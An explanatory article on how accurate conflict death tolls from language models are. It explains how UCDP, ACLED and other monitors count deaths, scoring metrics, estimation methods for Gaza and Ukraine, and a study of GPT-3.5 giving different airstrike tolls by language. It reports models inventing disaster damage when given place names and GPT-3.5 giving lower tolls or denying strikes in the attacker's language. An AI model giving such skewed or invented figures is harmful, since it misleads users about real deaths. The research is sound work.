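# How reliable are the conflict death and civilian casualty figures that language models give?

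## What a casualty figure is, and four ways a language model can produce one

A casualty figure is a count of the people an armed conflict has killed or injured. Governments, armed groups, hospitals, United Nations missions, journalists and academic projects all publish such counts, and many people now get them from chatbots. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers also use these models to extract death counts from news reports in bulk. Judging the models' figures requires first establishing the correct ones, which can be hard even for a single airstrike.

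If asked how many people the airstrikes on the Omid drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul killed on 16 March 2026, a chatbot could cite a real source for any of several figures. The next day, Afghanistan's Taliban government reported at least 400 dead and 250 injured (Sobhan, 2026, *400 killed in Pakistani strike on Kabul hospital*). The same day, UNAMA (2026), the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, reported only "dozens" of dead and injured. A day later, Reuters (2026) reported a UN count of 143 dead. In May, UNAMA reported a verified minimum of 269 dead in *Cross-border civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2026) and warned that the real figure "may be significantly higher". Hospital staff told the mission that the strikes had destroyed the patient records, and forensic workers could not identify several of the bodies. By then, the Afghan authorities put the toll at more than 411.

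### What a figure can count

Some of the spread is disagreement about the facts. Much of it comes from counting different things.

A fatality is a death, while a casualty is a person killed or injured. UNAMA verified 269 fatalities and 122 injuries at the hospital, a total of 391 casualties. That total is close to the Taliban government's death toll, so a reader who takes "casualty" to mean "death" would think the UN had nearly confirmed it. The same mistake would overstate civilian deaths in Afghanistan from the cross-border fighting of October 2025 by more than ten times, since 47 of the 503 civilian casualties there died. Specialists cannot always separate the dead from the injured either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose analysts record deadly events around the world, has 9,687 records in which it is unclear whether one person died or was only hurt or captured. These are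 about 3% of the total in *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024).

Casualty figures also differ in whose deaths they count. UNAMA's figures cover civilians. According to Pettersson's *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (2026), UCDP's "battle-related deaths" include both soldiers and civilians but exclude deaths from attacks aimed deliberately at civilians alone, which UCDP records in a separate category. The warring sides often dispute who was a civilian. Pakistan, for example, told UNAMA that its strikes in Kabul hit only military sites. Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status* explains that when accounts conflict, some recorders publish a range, some follow the majority of their sources and some give certain sources priority.

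Figures also change over time, and sometimes fall. The UN's count for Kabul nearly doubled between March and May. After missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, state media and officials gave tolls of 5, 24, 40, 53, 65, 85, 108 and then 148 within two days, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). Official tolls later rose to at least 168 and then fell. In April the local prosecutor announced 156 dead, including a six-month-old foetus. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) lists the same groups of victims without the foetus, which probably accounts for the difference of one. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has since named at least 157 dead.

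Databases have the same problem on a larger scale. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) examines data from ACLED, an organisation whose researchers record political violence worldwide and update their data weekly. For one week of June 2024 in Africa, ACLED's data contained 445 events at the end of that month and 870 by December. These figures count events rather than deaths, but a death total drawn from the earlier data would omit any deaths in the events added later.

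An event-level count covers one incident at one place and date, while a cumulative toll covers a whole war or period. UNAMA recorded 372 civilian deaths from the cross-border violence from January to March 2026, including the Omid deaths. A model that answered "372" to the question about the hospital would be wrong, even though the number is a genuine UN figure. It is also not the toll of the whole conflict for those months, because UNAMA has no mandate to monitor incidents inside Pakistan.

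All the figures so far are for direct deaths. The UN human rights office (OHCHR)'s *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) defines direct deaths as those that result from the conduct of hostilities, and indirect deaths as those that follow from lost access to essentials such as food or health care. Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths* gives the example of a seriously ill person who dies because fighting blocks the way to a hospital. An Omid patient who survived the bombs but died a month later for lack of treatment would count as an indirect death, and the tolls above probably wouldn't include that person.

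Public health researchers often estimate excess deaths instead, which *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime* describes as deaths above the number that would have occurred without the crisis. Excess deaths include both direct and indirect deaths, and studies seldom separate the two. Of the 43 studies in *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries* that quantified indirect deaths, only three reported them separately. In Gaza, the choice of definition has become part of the political argument. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports complaints that official tolls are too low because they omit indirect deaths and people missing under rubble. It also reports accusations that the health ministry inflates its data, for which recent studies found no systematic evidence.

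### Where a model's number comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a syllable, a word or a few digits. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a death toll the same way, without consulting a record of the deaths unless someone has supplied one or connected the model to a search tool. A setting called sampling temperature controls how random each pick is. At zero, the software picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often.

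The information a model has when it writes a casualty figure varies considerably from case to case, and the evidence on reliability divides the same way.

In recall, the model answers from training alone, without a document or search. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to recall death tolls, including that of an Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza on 21 August 2014. The model may never have learned the answer, or it may give the toll of a more famous strike or of the whole war. It cannot recall the toll of a strike that happened after its training data ends.

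In extraction, the user supplies a text and the model returns the number of deaths the text reports. Often the model can copy the number, but sometimes it has to infer it. For example, a report on the deaths of a 4-year-old girl and her mother contains one numeral, the girl's age, but the right count is two. Zhong, Dhuliawala and Stoehr (2023) give that example in *Extracting Victim Counts from Text*, along with another in which herders kill four people and then a farmer. For the second example, a rule-based parser returned four, while NT5-Gen, a small language model they had trained for the task, returned five. When a report gives the toll as "dozens" or "at least 330", no single number is strictly correct.

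Retrieval means that the system fetches documents, usually by web search, and answers from them. It has the same difficulties as extraction, and the system must also choose its sources. The search may bring up a first-day toll or one side's claim. Several pages that seem to agree may all repeat one news agency. OHCHR calls this circular reporting. Even one careful page can contain two different figures. The Airwars record for Minab opens with a minimum of 157 dead but still includes an older minimum of 152 further down.

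The language of the documents can matter too. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on conflicting texts in five languages. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model consistently favored the Chinese text 172 times and the Russian text 22 times. The tests did not concern death tolls, but a model could face a similar conflict between Hebrew and Arabic reports of the same strike.

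Estimation is giving a number for a place and period without a report to draw on, such as the deaths in one country in one month, which may be in the future. Political scientists have long done this with statistical models. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which entrants were asked to estimate the uncertainty as well as the number. A language model may answer from a country's general reputation for violence and miss what changed that month.

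These routes can overlap. A chatbot with web search can find nothing useful and answer from memory without saying so. Recalled knowledge can also override evidence that the model has in front of it. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 current models satellite images of intact buildings and asked whether a disaster had damaged them. With no place name, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time. The rate was 12.6% when the request named the place, which had a known disaster in its history, and 21.6% when it also gave the disaster's date. Because the study used images and not news text, it doesn't show that a model reading a report of a small strike in Gaza would inflate the count in the same way, but it is a reason not to assume that a model given a document will report the document's figure accurately.

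### Three things "reliable" can mean

Accuracy is how close a model's answer is to a reference count, the human-made figure a tester scores it against. The reference count may not be the true number. An answer of 411 for the Omid hospital is 142 too high if the reference count is UNAMA's 269, but about right if it is the Afghan authorities' figure.

A model is consistent if it gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or asks it in another language. Temperature alone will produce some variation, so a single reply is weak evidence of how the model usually answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel therefore asked each question 50 times in each language at a temperature of 0.6. They used zero for the translation steps, where they wanted the same output every time. Averaging repeated answers reduces the random variation within one language, but it doesn't remove a gap between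 two languages. A model can also be consistent and wrong if it gives the same mistaken toll every time.

The last property is willingness to say that the figure is unknown. Nobody has established how many patients were in the Omid hospital that night, so a good answer would give the UN's verified minimum and the authorities' higher claim, and say that the exact toll is unsettled. Steinert and Kazenwadel label a reply "evasive" if it says the strike never happened or describes a different one, but not if it only says the exact number is unknown.

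Zhong and colleagues treat calibration as part of reliability. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A model that always declines to answer makes no errors but is useless, so any accuracy figure should be reported with the share of questions left unanswered. When Chen and colleagues tried common safeguards against the false damage reports, none removed the effect completely, and the safeguards either made the models miss real damage or left more cases unanswered.

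### How testers score the answers

Most studies reduce a model's performance to one or two numbers, and the choice of measure can change which model looks better. Suppose two models give death counts for five strikes.

| Strike | Reference count | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| D | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| E | 30 | 34 | 50 |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of answers that equal the reference count. Model X scores 0% (0 of 5) and Model Y scores 80% (4 of 5).

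Mean absolute error is the average amount by which a model's figures are off, whether too high or too low. Model X is off by 4 deaths every time, so its mean absolute error is 4 deaths. Model Y is off by 20 on one of its five figures and exact on the rest, so its mean absolute error is also 4 (20 divided by 5).

Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss. It is √(80/5) = 4 for Model X and √(400/5), or about 8.9, for Model Y, so Model Y now looks more than twice as bad, entirely because of strike E. Squaring makes a miss of 20 count a hundred times as much as a miss of 2. In most wars, a few events kill far more people than the rest, so one badly misjudged massacre can dominate the score even when hundreds of other answers are good.

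Yes-or-no labels, such as whether a report describes any civilian deaths, need other measures. Suppose 4 out of 10 reports describe civilian deaths, and a model flags 5 reports, 3 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged reports that describe civilian deaths, here 3/5 or 0.60. The recall score, which is unrelated to recall from memory, is the share of reports describing civilian deaths that the model flagged, here 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It is low if either one is low, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

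F1 is sometimes also used to score counts, but there it has a different meaning. Zhong and colleagues split each number into its digits and measure the overlap, which gives partial credit for matching digits rather than for being close in value. If the reference count is 34 and the model answers 340, two of the answer's three digits match and both of the reference's digits are present, so the answer gets an F1 of 0.8 even though the toll is ten times too high.

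## How human monitors count the dead, and how uncertain their counts are

All of these scores depend on a reference count, and the people who compile one have rarely seen the attack or the bodies. They work from news articles, hospital statements, social media posts and other organisations' reports, and they need rules for what to do when these sources disagree.

### One airstrike, from news report to database

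Take an invented case. Government aircraft bomb a rebel-held town. The police report 14 dead, the local hospital 19 and a rebel spokesman 26.

UCDP would probably find these reports in its monthly search of Factiva, a news archive. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) lists the search terms, which include "kill", "dead", "wounded" and "massacre". Most of the results come from Reuters, Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press, Xinhua and the BBC's translations of local news. The analysts then search again in more languages and in local media, NGO reports and social media. They do this mainly for events that still lack details UCDP needs, and for conflicts a few deaths short of the 25 a year that UCDP requires to call a conflict active.

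Next, an analyst decides whether the airstrike qualifies as an event. UCDP's definition requires that an organised group used armed force against another such group or against civilians, and directly killed at least one person at a specific place and date. UCDP records the place as a town or village, never a street or neighborhood. Two strikes on different parts of one city on the same day therefore have the same coordinates and date, which makes it hard to match a question about one of them to the right record.

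According to Pettersson, when sources give different death counts, UCDP uses the most reliable source's figure as its best estimate if the analyst can tell which source that is. Otherwise it normally uses the lower figure. Suppose the police report 14 deaths, a hospital reports 19 and the rebels claim 26. The best estimate is 19 if the analyst trusts the hospital most, and 14 if the police and the hospital seem equally reliable. The low estimate would be 14 in both cases, and the high estimate would be 26 if the rebels' claim seemed plausible. UCDP tries to leave out unreasonable claims, so a rebel claim of 300 would probably not appear in its estimates.

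The best estimate is the sum of each warring side's deaths, civilian deaths, and deaths of people whose status is unknown. A best estimate of 19 might include 4 rebels, 9 civilians and 6 people of unknown status. The recorded civilian death count would then be 9, although as many as 15 of the dead may have been civilians.

Before each release, software runs more than 50 tests on the data and a project leader checks it by hand. The software can flag a problem, but a person has to correct it. Coders and managers also meet at least once a week to settle inconsistencies.

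UCDP's low and high estimates reflect what the sources reported and how far the analysts trusted them, so they are not a margin of error. In one table, the 2024 preprint of *The underreported death toll of wars* classes about 76% of UCDP's records as events with a single trusted figure, which makes the low, best and high estimates identical. The exact share is unclear, because according to a footnote in the same preprint, the low and best estimates match in only "around half" of records. Another 11% or so of records in the table have a best estimate of zero and a high estimate above zero. UCDP does this when, for example, the only claim comes from a biased source, or the analyst suspects that the event is already in the data under another date.

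Some reports give only a total, such as 29 deaths in six days of clashes along a front line. UCDP enters these as summary events and subtracts any deaths that it can record separately. If analysts can trace 11 of the 29 deaths to particular clashes, the summary event records the other 18. If a report gives one total for attacks on several villages, the software divides the deaths among the villages as evenly as possible, regardless of how many people died in each.

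These choices fit UCDP's purpose, which Högbladh describes as producing data that researchers can compare across countries and years, rather than the most complete and accurate picture of one conflict at one time. Testers who use UCDP to check a model's answer about a single strike are using the data for something more demanding. The current version ends on 31 December 2025, so testers can't use it to check how many people died at the Omid hospital.

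### ACLED's rules, and its later changes

ACLED also relies on published reports and does not verify the deaths itself, but it follows different rules, which are set out in *Fatalities* (2023). When sources disagree, ACLED records the most conservative figure. For the invented airstrike, that would be 14, even if the hospital seemed more reliable than the police.

The two databases also have different rules for turning vague words into numbers. If a report says that "dozens" died, UCDP normally records 24 and ACLED records 12. For "hundreds", UCDP records 200 and ACLED 100. If a report says people died but gives no indication of how many, ACLED records 10 when similar events in the area have usually killed more than that, and 3 otherwise. If a report mentions only "casualties", ACLED assumes they were all injured and records zero deaths. UCDP records 2, but only if the source is using the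 word to mean deaths.

For a battle that killed 12 people over three days, ACLED records three events with 4 deaths each. A model that answers "12" gives the correct total for the battle, but its figure doesn't match any of the three records.

Figures for civilian deaths are even easier to misread. UCDP counts civilians who die in crossfire or in a strike on a military target as civilian deaths. ACLED doesn't split an event's dead by group, so its totals for civilian fatalities cover only events in which civilians were the target. If a strike on a barracks also kills ten civilians in the house next door, UCDP should add ten deaths to its civilian count, while ACLED includes them in its overall total but not its civilian one.

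Researchers at the two projects have disagreed about such differences. Raleigh, Kishi and Linke (2023) argued that datasets' scope, sources and coding choices can obscure patterns of political instability. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, replied that UCDP tries to capture only three kinds of lethal organised violence (conflicts that involve a state, conflicts between other armed groups, and attacks on civilians), not all political violence. A similar dispute arose earlier over Colombia. According to *The underreported death toll of wars*, a 2006 study found that international datasets missed many deaths there, and that UCDP's shortfall came largely from its definition of armed conflict, which left out attacks on civilians. UCDP has since added a category for such attacks, which would cover at least part of the gap.

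ACLED accepts that its method may undercount. For the first year of Sudan's war, from April 2023, ACLED (2024) recorded close to 19,000 deaths and noted that the true number was probably much higher. A UN panel of experts had cited intelligence sources who put the dead at 10,000 to 15,000 in the city of El Geneina alone. *War time mortality in Sudan* estimates that violence killed 26,024 people in Khartoum State between April 2023 and June 2024, more than the 20,178 deaths in ACLED's toll for the same period. But the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 12,571 to 58,704, so the true number for Khartoum could be lower than ACLED's toll. ACLED points out that some other estimates for Sudan are higher because they include deaths from hunger and lack of medical care, which ACLED leaves out.

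ACLED revises its figures up or down when better information arrives. In September 2024, for example, it added new events and death estimates from Human Rights Watch to its Sudan data. UCDP revises its older figures once a year.

ACLED also keeps adding events long after they happened. Razakason and colleagues downloaded its Africa data every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks and about 84% within 20 weeks. Some of the rest came in very large batches. On one day in January 2025, ACLED added 3,901 events in South Sudan from a single source, all more than 40 weeks old.

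Events appear in ACLED sooner when they involve more deaths or happen in democracies or places with internet access. Events in Sudan tended to appear in the first five weeks, whereas in Cameroon the chance of an event's appearing peaked around week 13. If a model's answers are compared with ACLED too early, correct answers about small attacks are the most likely to be marked wrong, because ACLED may not have recorded those attacks yet. The study covers only when events first appear, not how often ACLED later changes the number of deaths.

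### Recording strikes and names

Airwars investigates individual strikes and tries to name the dead, as it did at Minab. Iraq Body Count has compiled the violent deaths of civilians in Iraq since the 2003 invasion, incident by incident. If two reports give different tolls, a list of names can show whether they describe the same people, and relatives can point out that someone was left off or is still alive. But naming people takes time, and some bodies are never identified.

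Counts can be very good when researchers have enough time. *The underreported death toll of wars* cites the Kosovo Memory Book, a record of the people killed in Kosovo from 1998 to 2000, which researchers believe includes nearly all of them. Few wars have a similar record. The same paper cites a comparison of Iraq Body Count's data with non-journalistic sources, which found that journalists tended to miss incidents with little violence. But they were more likely than military sources to report incidents involving civilians, because the military sources mostly recorded dead combatants.

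These organisations are not fully independent of the databases. Högbladh lists Airwars and Iraq Body Count among UCDP's sources for Iraq, and Airwars among those for Syria and Yemen. If UCDP and Airwars give the same toll for a strike in Mosul, UCDP may have taken the figure from Airwars.

### What UCDP's own coders believe

Pettersson writes that the number of deaths may be higher than UCDP's high estimate, but is "very unlikely" to be lower than the best estimate. For *The underreported death toll of wars* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Paola Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's coders how many more deaths there might be. The details and figures below are from the 2024 preprint.

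The researchers first held a workshop with 15 coders to discuss uncertainty and try out the questions. In May and June 2023, 13 coders filled in the questionnaire, each working alone. It listed recorded death counts from 0 to 100,000 and asked how likely the true number was to fall within various ranges. The coders answered for each type of violence, and for countries with good information and countries with poor information. For an event recorded as 13 deaths, one coder's answers implied a 64% chance that the true number was exactly 13, a 19% chance that it was 14 to 24 and a 12% chance that it was 4 to 12.

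The researchers then looked for a curve that would reproduce these answers and fill in the counts they had not asked about. The best fit combined a spike at UCDP's recorded number with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. This means the coders think UCDP's number is often exactly right, and usually too low when it is wrong.

For an event recorded at one death, the average of this curve is more than double the recorded number. For an event recorded at 100 deaths, it is about 130. The average matches the recorded number at around 23,000 deaths, and above that the coders lean slightly towards thinking the recorded number is too high. They are also wary of some of the numbers that stand for vague words. When UCDP has recorded 24, for example, they know that the report may have said "dozens" and that the media may have exaggerated. These suspicions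 of overcounting fit poorly with Pettersson's "very unlikely".

The type of violence made little difference to how certain the coders were. They were slightly more certain about conflicts involving a state than about the other two types when information was good, and slightly less certain when it was poor.

The model's estimate for a whole war depends on how the deaths are divided among events. For Syria in 2020–2022, the estimate was almost 60% above UCDP's total, because the deaths are spread over many small events, whose counts the model raises the most. For Ethiopia in the same years, where a single record accounts for 75,340 deaths, the estimate was close to UCDP's total, with about a 10% chance that UCDP was at least 10,000 too low and about the same chance that it was at least 10,000 too high. The gap was larger for Syria even though the coders consider information from Syria good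 and information from Ethiopia bad, because the final model doesn't take the quality of a country's information into account.

I would be cautious with the 60%.

The method relies on what 13 people believe, and nobody compared their answers with a known death toll. It also draws each event's error separately, so high and low errors partly cancel out in the total. If one cause, such as press censorship, pushes all the counts in a country in the same direction, the real uncertainty is wider than the method's estimate.

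Some outside evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the political scientist Nils Weidmann compared UCDP's records with the US military's. Razakason and colleagues report that he found the casualty counts comparatively robust. But according to *The underreported death toll of wars*, only 53% of the events overlapped between the two datasets. Events missing from UCDP's database may therefore affect a war's cumulative toll more than errors in the recorded events do. The coder survey does not cover the missing events.

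### When both sides publish their own numbers

In one week of September 2022, Russia's defence minister put the number of Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine at 5,937, and Ukraine's defence ministry put it at 55,510. Averaging the two would make little sense because both governments had reasons to distort the figure. In *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate that distortion.

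One statistical model uses 4,609 claims about deaths, injuries and lost equipment from the first year of the full-scale war. It treats each claim as the real loss multiplied by a bias factor, which depends on who made the claim, whose losses it concerns and what kind of loss it is. If a source's factor is 0.3, a claim of 300 deaths points to about 1,000. The model estimates the factors and the losses together, using reports of other losses, such as tanks, to help fill gaps in reports of deaths.

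| Loss by 23 February 2023 | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military deaths | 76,687 | 38,670–139,772 |
| Ukrainian military deaths | 17,223 | 6,219–39,105 |
| Civilian deaths in Ukraine | 13,287 | 4,081–32,399 |
| Russian military casualties (dead and injured) | 218,800 | 108,432–397,361 |

The model's estimate was 31,532 Russian deaths as of the date of the Russian minister's statement. Russian sources reported an estimated 0.3 or so deaths for every Russian soldier killed, and about 4.3 for every Ukrainian soldier killed. Ukrainian sources seemed to report nearly twice as many Russian deaths as occurred, but the uncertainty interval for that ratio starts at 1.0, which would mean no bias.

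Such ratios are easy to misstate. The preprint of *The underreported death toll of wars* cites this study as finding that Russia under-reports its deaths by 30%, but the study found that Russian sources reported about 30% of the deaths and left out the other 70%.

There is no known true toll to check the model's estimates against. "Bias" here means distance from the model's own estimate, and the model treats a source as unbiased unless the data indicate otherwise. It could not detect an error that all the sources shared. Ukrainian sources made 3,858 of the claims, about 84%, and only 67 claims concerned Ukrainian military deaths. The wide intervals are probably the most useful part of the result. Chatbot estimates of 50,000 and 120,000 Russian deaths in the first year would both fall inside the range.

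### Estimating the deaths that no list contains

If two organisations have each made a list of the dead, the overlap between the lists can give an idea of how many people are on neither. Suppose that one list has 600 names, the other has 500, and 300 names are on both. The first list contains 300 of the second list's 500 names, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the deaths, then there were 600 / 0.6 = 1,000 deaths. The usual way to write this is

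600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000.

Together the lists name 600 + 500 − 300 = 800 different people, so the estimate implies that 200 deaths are on neither list.

This works only if the lists are independent, which means that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In a war, the lists often aren't independent. Suppose again that 1,000 people died, but both organisations got most of their names from the same hospitals, so 400 people are on both lists. The formula gives 600 × 500 / 400 = 750 deaths. The lists now name 700 people, so the estimate implies that 50 are missing, when the real number is 300.

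The estimate can also be too high. If each organisation works mainly in territory held by a different side, the overlap might be only 200, and the formula would give 1,500 deaths. This is a realistic worry, since *The underreported death toll of wars* cites research on Syria that found human rights groups had documented deaths more completely in areas under one side's control.

Errors in matching names also change the estimate. If the organisations spell names differently and the researchers miss 60 of the 300 true matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,250. If they wrongly match different people who have the same name, the estimate falls. With three or more lists, researchers can test whether particular pairs of lists depend on each other and adjust for it. Adding lists does not correct for people who had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as a family that died together under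 a building with nobody left to report them.

### Gaza

Researchers have checked the official death toll in Gaza in more than one way. Gaza's Health Ministry publishes a running total and has released lists of the dead it has identified. Jamaluddine and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, applied the overlap method to Gaza, where hospital and official records were incomplete. The method's main weakness matters there because people whose bodies never reached a hospital may also be less likely to appear in other records, which would make the estimate too low.

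In a household survey, interviewers ask a representative sample of families who has died and how, then scale the answers up to the whole population. This method doesn't use the lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 families. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where one of the researchers works, it was the first independent and representative survey in Gaza during the war. It found that at least 75,200 people had died violently between October 2023 and January 2025, about one and a half times the authorities' figure of about 49,000.

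Surveys can also be wrong. Each death in the sample represents many in the population, so a few mistaken answers can noticeably shift the total, and families with no survivors can't be surveyed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the ministry inflated its total. If it had, a survey of families should have produced a lower number, not a much higher one. The result gives more support to critics who think the official toll is too low. It can't show that every name on the ministry's lists is correct, and a count of violent deaths doesn't show how many of the dead were fighters.

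The share of women and children is harder to pin down than the total, because publishers calculate it for different groups of the dead. Some use all reported deaths, some use only identified deaths, and the UN also publishes shares for the deaths it has verified. An invented example shows how far apart the results can be without anyone making an error:

| Group | Deaths | Women and children | Share |
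|---|---|---|---|
| All reported deaths | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| Identified deaths | 700 | 350 | 50% |
| UN-verified deaths | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The authorities know the age and sex of the 700 people they have identified. For the other 300, they may rely on media reports or rough descriptions of the bodies, which in this example suggest that 240 were women and children. These sources could be wrong. The unidentified dead may also really differ from the identified dead, for instance because whole families died in their homes and nobody was left to identify them.

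Investigators can verify some incidents more easily than others. If they have the most success verifying strikes on homes, women and children will make up a larger share of verified deaths than of all deaths. The 70% figure would then be accurate for those 200 people but too high for the war as a whole.

If a publisher switches from the first row to the second, the number of women and children drops from 590 to 350. Readers may conclude that 240 of them did not die, when the publisher has only stopped counting people it can't yet identify. A model that combines the total from one row with the percentage from another makes an error, even though both numbers have a source. For example, multiplying 1,000 deaths by the UN's 70% gives 700 women and children, a figure that nobody reported.

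### What this means for scoring a model

A model's answer can differ from the reference count and still be reasonable. For the invented airstrike, an answer of 19 matches UCDP exactly if its analyst trusted the hospital, but is 5 too high by ACLED's rules. An answer of 26 matches neither count but equals UCDP's high estimate. An answer of 75,000 violent deaths in Gaza up to January 2025 would be about 26,000 above the official toll but very close to the survey's estimate. Testers can reduce the problem by stating which database and version they used, checking that the question and the reference count cover the same deaths, and reporting both how many answers match exactly and how many fall between the low and high estimates. A large miss is still informative, because no choice of source would make 400 a good answer for the airstrike.

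Agreement between a model and a database can also mislead, because both may have relied on the same early news report and repeated its mistakes. A model trained on UCDP's records could also learn to answer "24" whenever a report says that dozens died, and it would match the database each time even though nobody had counted 24 bodies.

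## Experiments that ask models from memory how many died in an airstrike

Steinert and Kazenwadel ran the main test of how well models recall death tolls. They asked GPT-3.5 about Israeli and Turkish airstrikes to find out whether people on opposite sides of a war get different figures because they ask in different languages. They released a small version of the study as a preprint in July 2023, and the *Journal of Peace Research* published the full version online in November 2024 and in a 2025 issue.

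### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose two conflicts in which the side with an air force speaks a different language from the group it attacks. The languages were Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes on Palestinians, and Turkish and Kurmanji, the northern form of Kurdish, for Turkish strikes on Kurds.

Using both language pairs helps test whether GPT-3.5 simply gives higher tolls in whichever language it had more text in. Arabic has more speakers than Hebrew (380 million compared with about 9 million), but Kurmanji has fewer than Turkish (15–20 million compared with 90–100 million). If the amount of text explained the difference, figures would be higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, but also higher in Turkish than in Kurmanji.

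Steinert and Kazenwadel searched UCDP for records whose source articles mentioned an airstrike and drew 50 at random for each conflict. They turned each record into a question that gave the attacker, the date and the place. One question, for example, asked for the number of people killed when Turkish aircraft struck Midyat on 8 August 2015. They had tried other wordings and kept the one that most often produced a number.

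A script then took each question through the same steps in each language:

1. GPT-3.5 translated the question into, say, Hebrew, at a temperature of zero. It also translated an instruction that gave the model a role: "You are an expert of quantitative military history."
2. A fresh session received only the Hebrew text and answered in Hebrew, at a temperature of 0.6. The script repeated this step 50 times.
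3. GPT-3.5 translated the answers back into English.
4. The researchers read the answers and recorded the numbers by hand. Native speakers checked a random sample for translation problems.

With 50 strikes and 50 repeats, that makes 2,500 answers in each language and 10,000 in all.

When Steinert and Kazenwadel gave GPT-3.5 the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant", too many replies gave vague quantities, and the share of vague replies depended on the language. Giving the model the role of a military historian mostly fixed this, but it meant that the experiment measured the number GPT-3.5 gave when pushed for one. The researchers assume that users who kept asking for an exact figure would have got similar results. Someone who asked once, without the role, may often have got no exact figure.

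### The gap between languages

GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls when asked in the attacker's language in both conflicts. The Steinert and Kazenwadel preprint had already found this with far fewer strikes.

| | Preprint, 2023 | Article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per conflict | 10 | 50 |
| Repeats per question and language | 10 | 50 |
| Hebrew figures below Arabic | 26 ± 9% | 34 ± 11% |
| Turkish figures below Kurdish | 28 ± 12% | 33 ± 12% |
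| Evasive answers, Hebrew and Arabic | 29 and 5 | 50 and 7 |
| Evasive answers, Turkish and Kurdish | 38 and 0 | 52 and 0 |

The figures combine deaths of fighters and civilians. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 gave a higher toll in Arabic than in Hebrew for eight of the ten Israeli strikes and a higher toll in Hebrew for one. It gave a toll for the remaining strike only in Arabic. For the ten Turkish strikes, the toll was higher in Kurdish for seven and in Turkish for two, and GPT-3.5 gave a toll for the remaining strike only in Kurdish.

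The preprint, which used a small sample, reported slightly more injured people in Hebrew than in Arabic and suggested that Hebrew sources might describe some of the dead as injured. In the larger sample of 50 strikes, the number of injured, like the number of deaths, was higher in Arabic.

### What "34% lower" means

The percentages come from an unusual formula. For each strike, Steinert and Kazenwadel took the average toll in each language and divided the difference by the mean of the two. They then averaged the results over the strikes. For Arabic and Hebrew, this is

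gap = (1/N) × Σ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ) / [(Aᵢ + Hᵢ)/2],

where Aᵢ is the average Arabic figure for strike i, Hᵢ is the average Hebrew figure, and N is the number of strikes for which GPT-3.5 gave tolls in both languages.

Suppose that for one strike the Arabic answers average 20 deaths and the Hebrew answers average 14.2. The gap is the difference divided by the mean of the two, 5.8/17.1, or 34%. Most people would instead say that the Hebrew figure is 29% lower than the Arabic one (5.8/20), or that the Arabic figure is 41% higher than the Hebrew one (5.8/14.2).

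The University of Zurich's press release, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, quotes Steinert as saying that the Arabic estimates were on average "34% higher". The release opens by wrongly describing these estimates as numbers of civilian casualties, although the 34% covers everyone killed.

The formula does have the advantage of limiting how much one strike can affect the result. If GPT-3.5 gave 100 deaths in Arabic and 2 in Hebrew, an ordinary percentage would put the Arabic figure 4,900% higher, and that strike would outweigh the other 49. On Steinert and Kazenwadel's measure the gap is 98/51, or 192%, and no strike can exceed 200%.

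The disadvantage is that all strikes count equally, whatever their size. Death tolls of two and one give a gap of 67%, and so do tolls of 200 and 100. The average therefore can't be used to work out how many deaths were missing from the Hebrew answers in total. The conversion from 34% to 29% is also exact only for a single strike. Two strikes with gaps of 68% and 0% also average 34%, but their Hebrew figures would be 51% and 0% below the Arabic ones, an average of about 25%.

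The "±11" is a standard error, which measures how much the average would vary across different samples of strikes. An average of 34 is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The standard error is still surprisingly large. Going from 10 strikes to 50 should normally cut it by more than half, but it rose slightly for Hebrew and Arabic and stayed the same for Turkish and Kurdish. Perhaps the added strikes varied much more, or GPT-3.5 gave tolls in both languages for only some of them.

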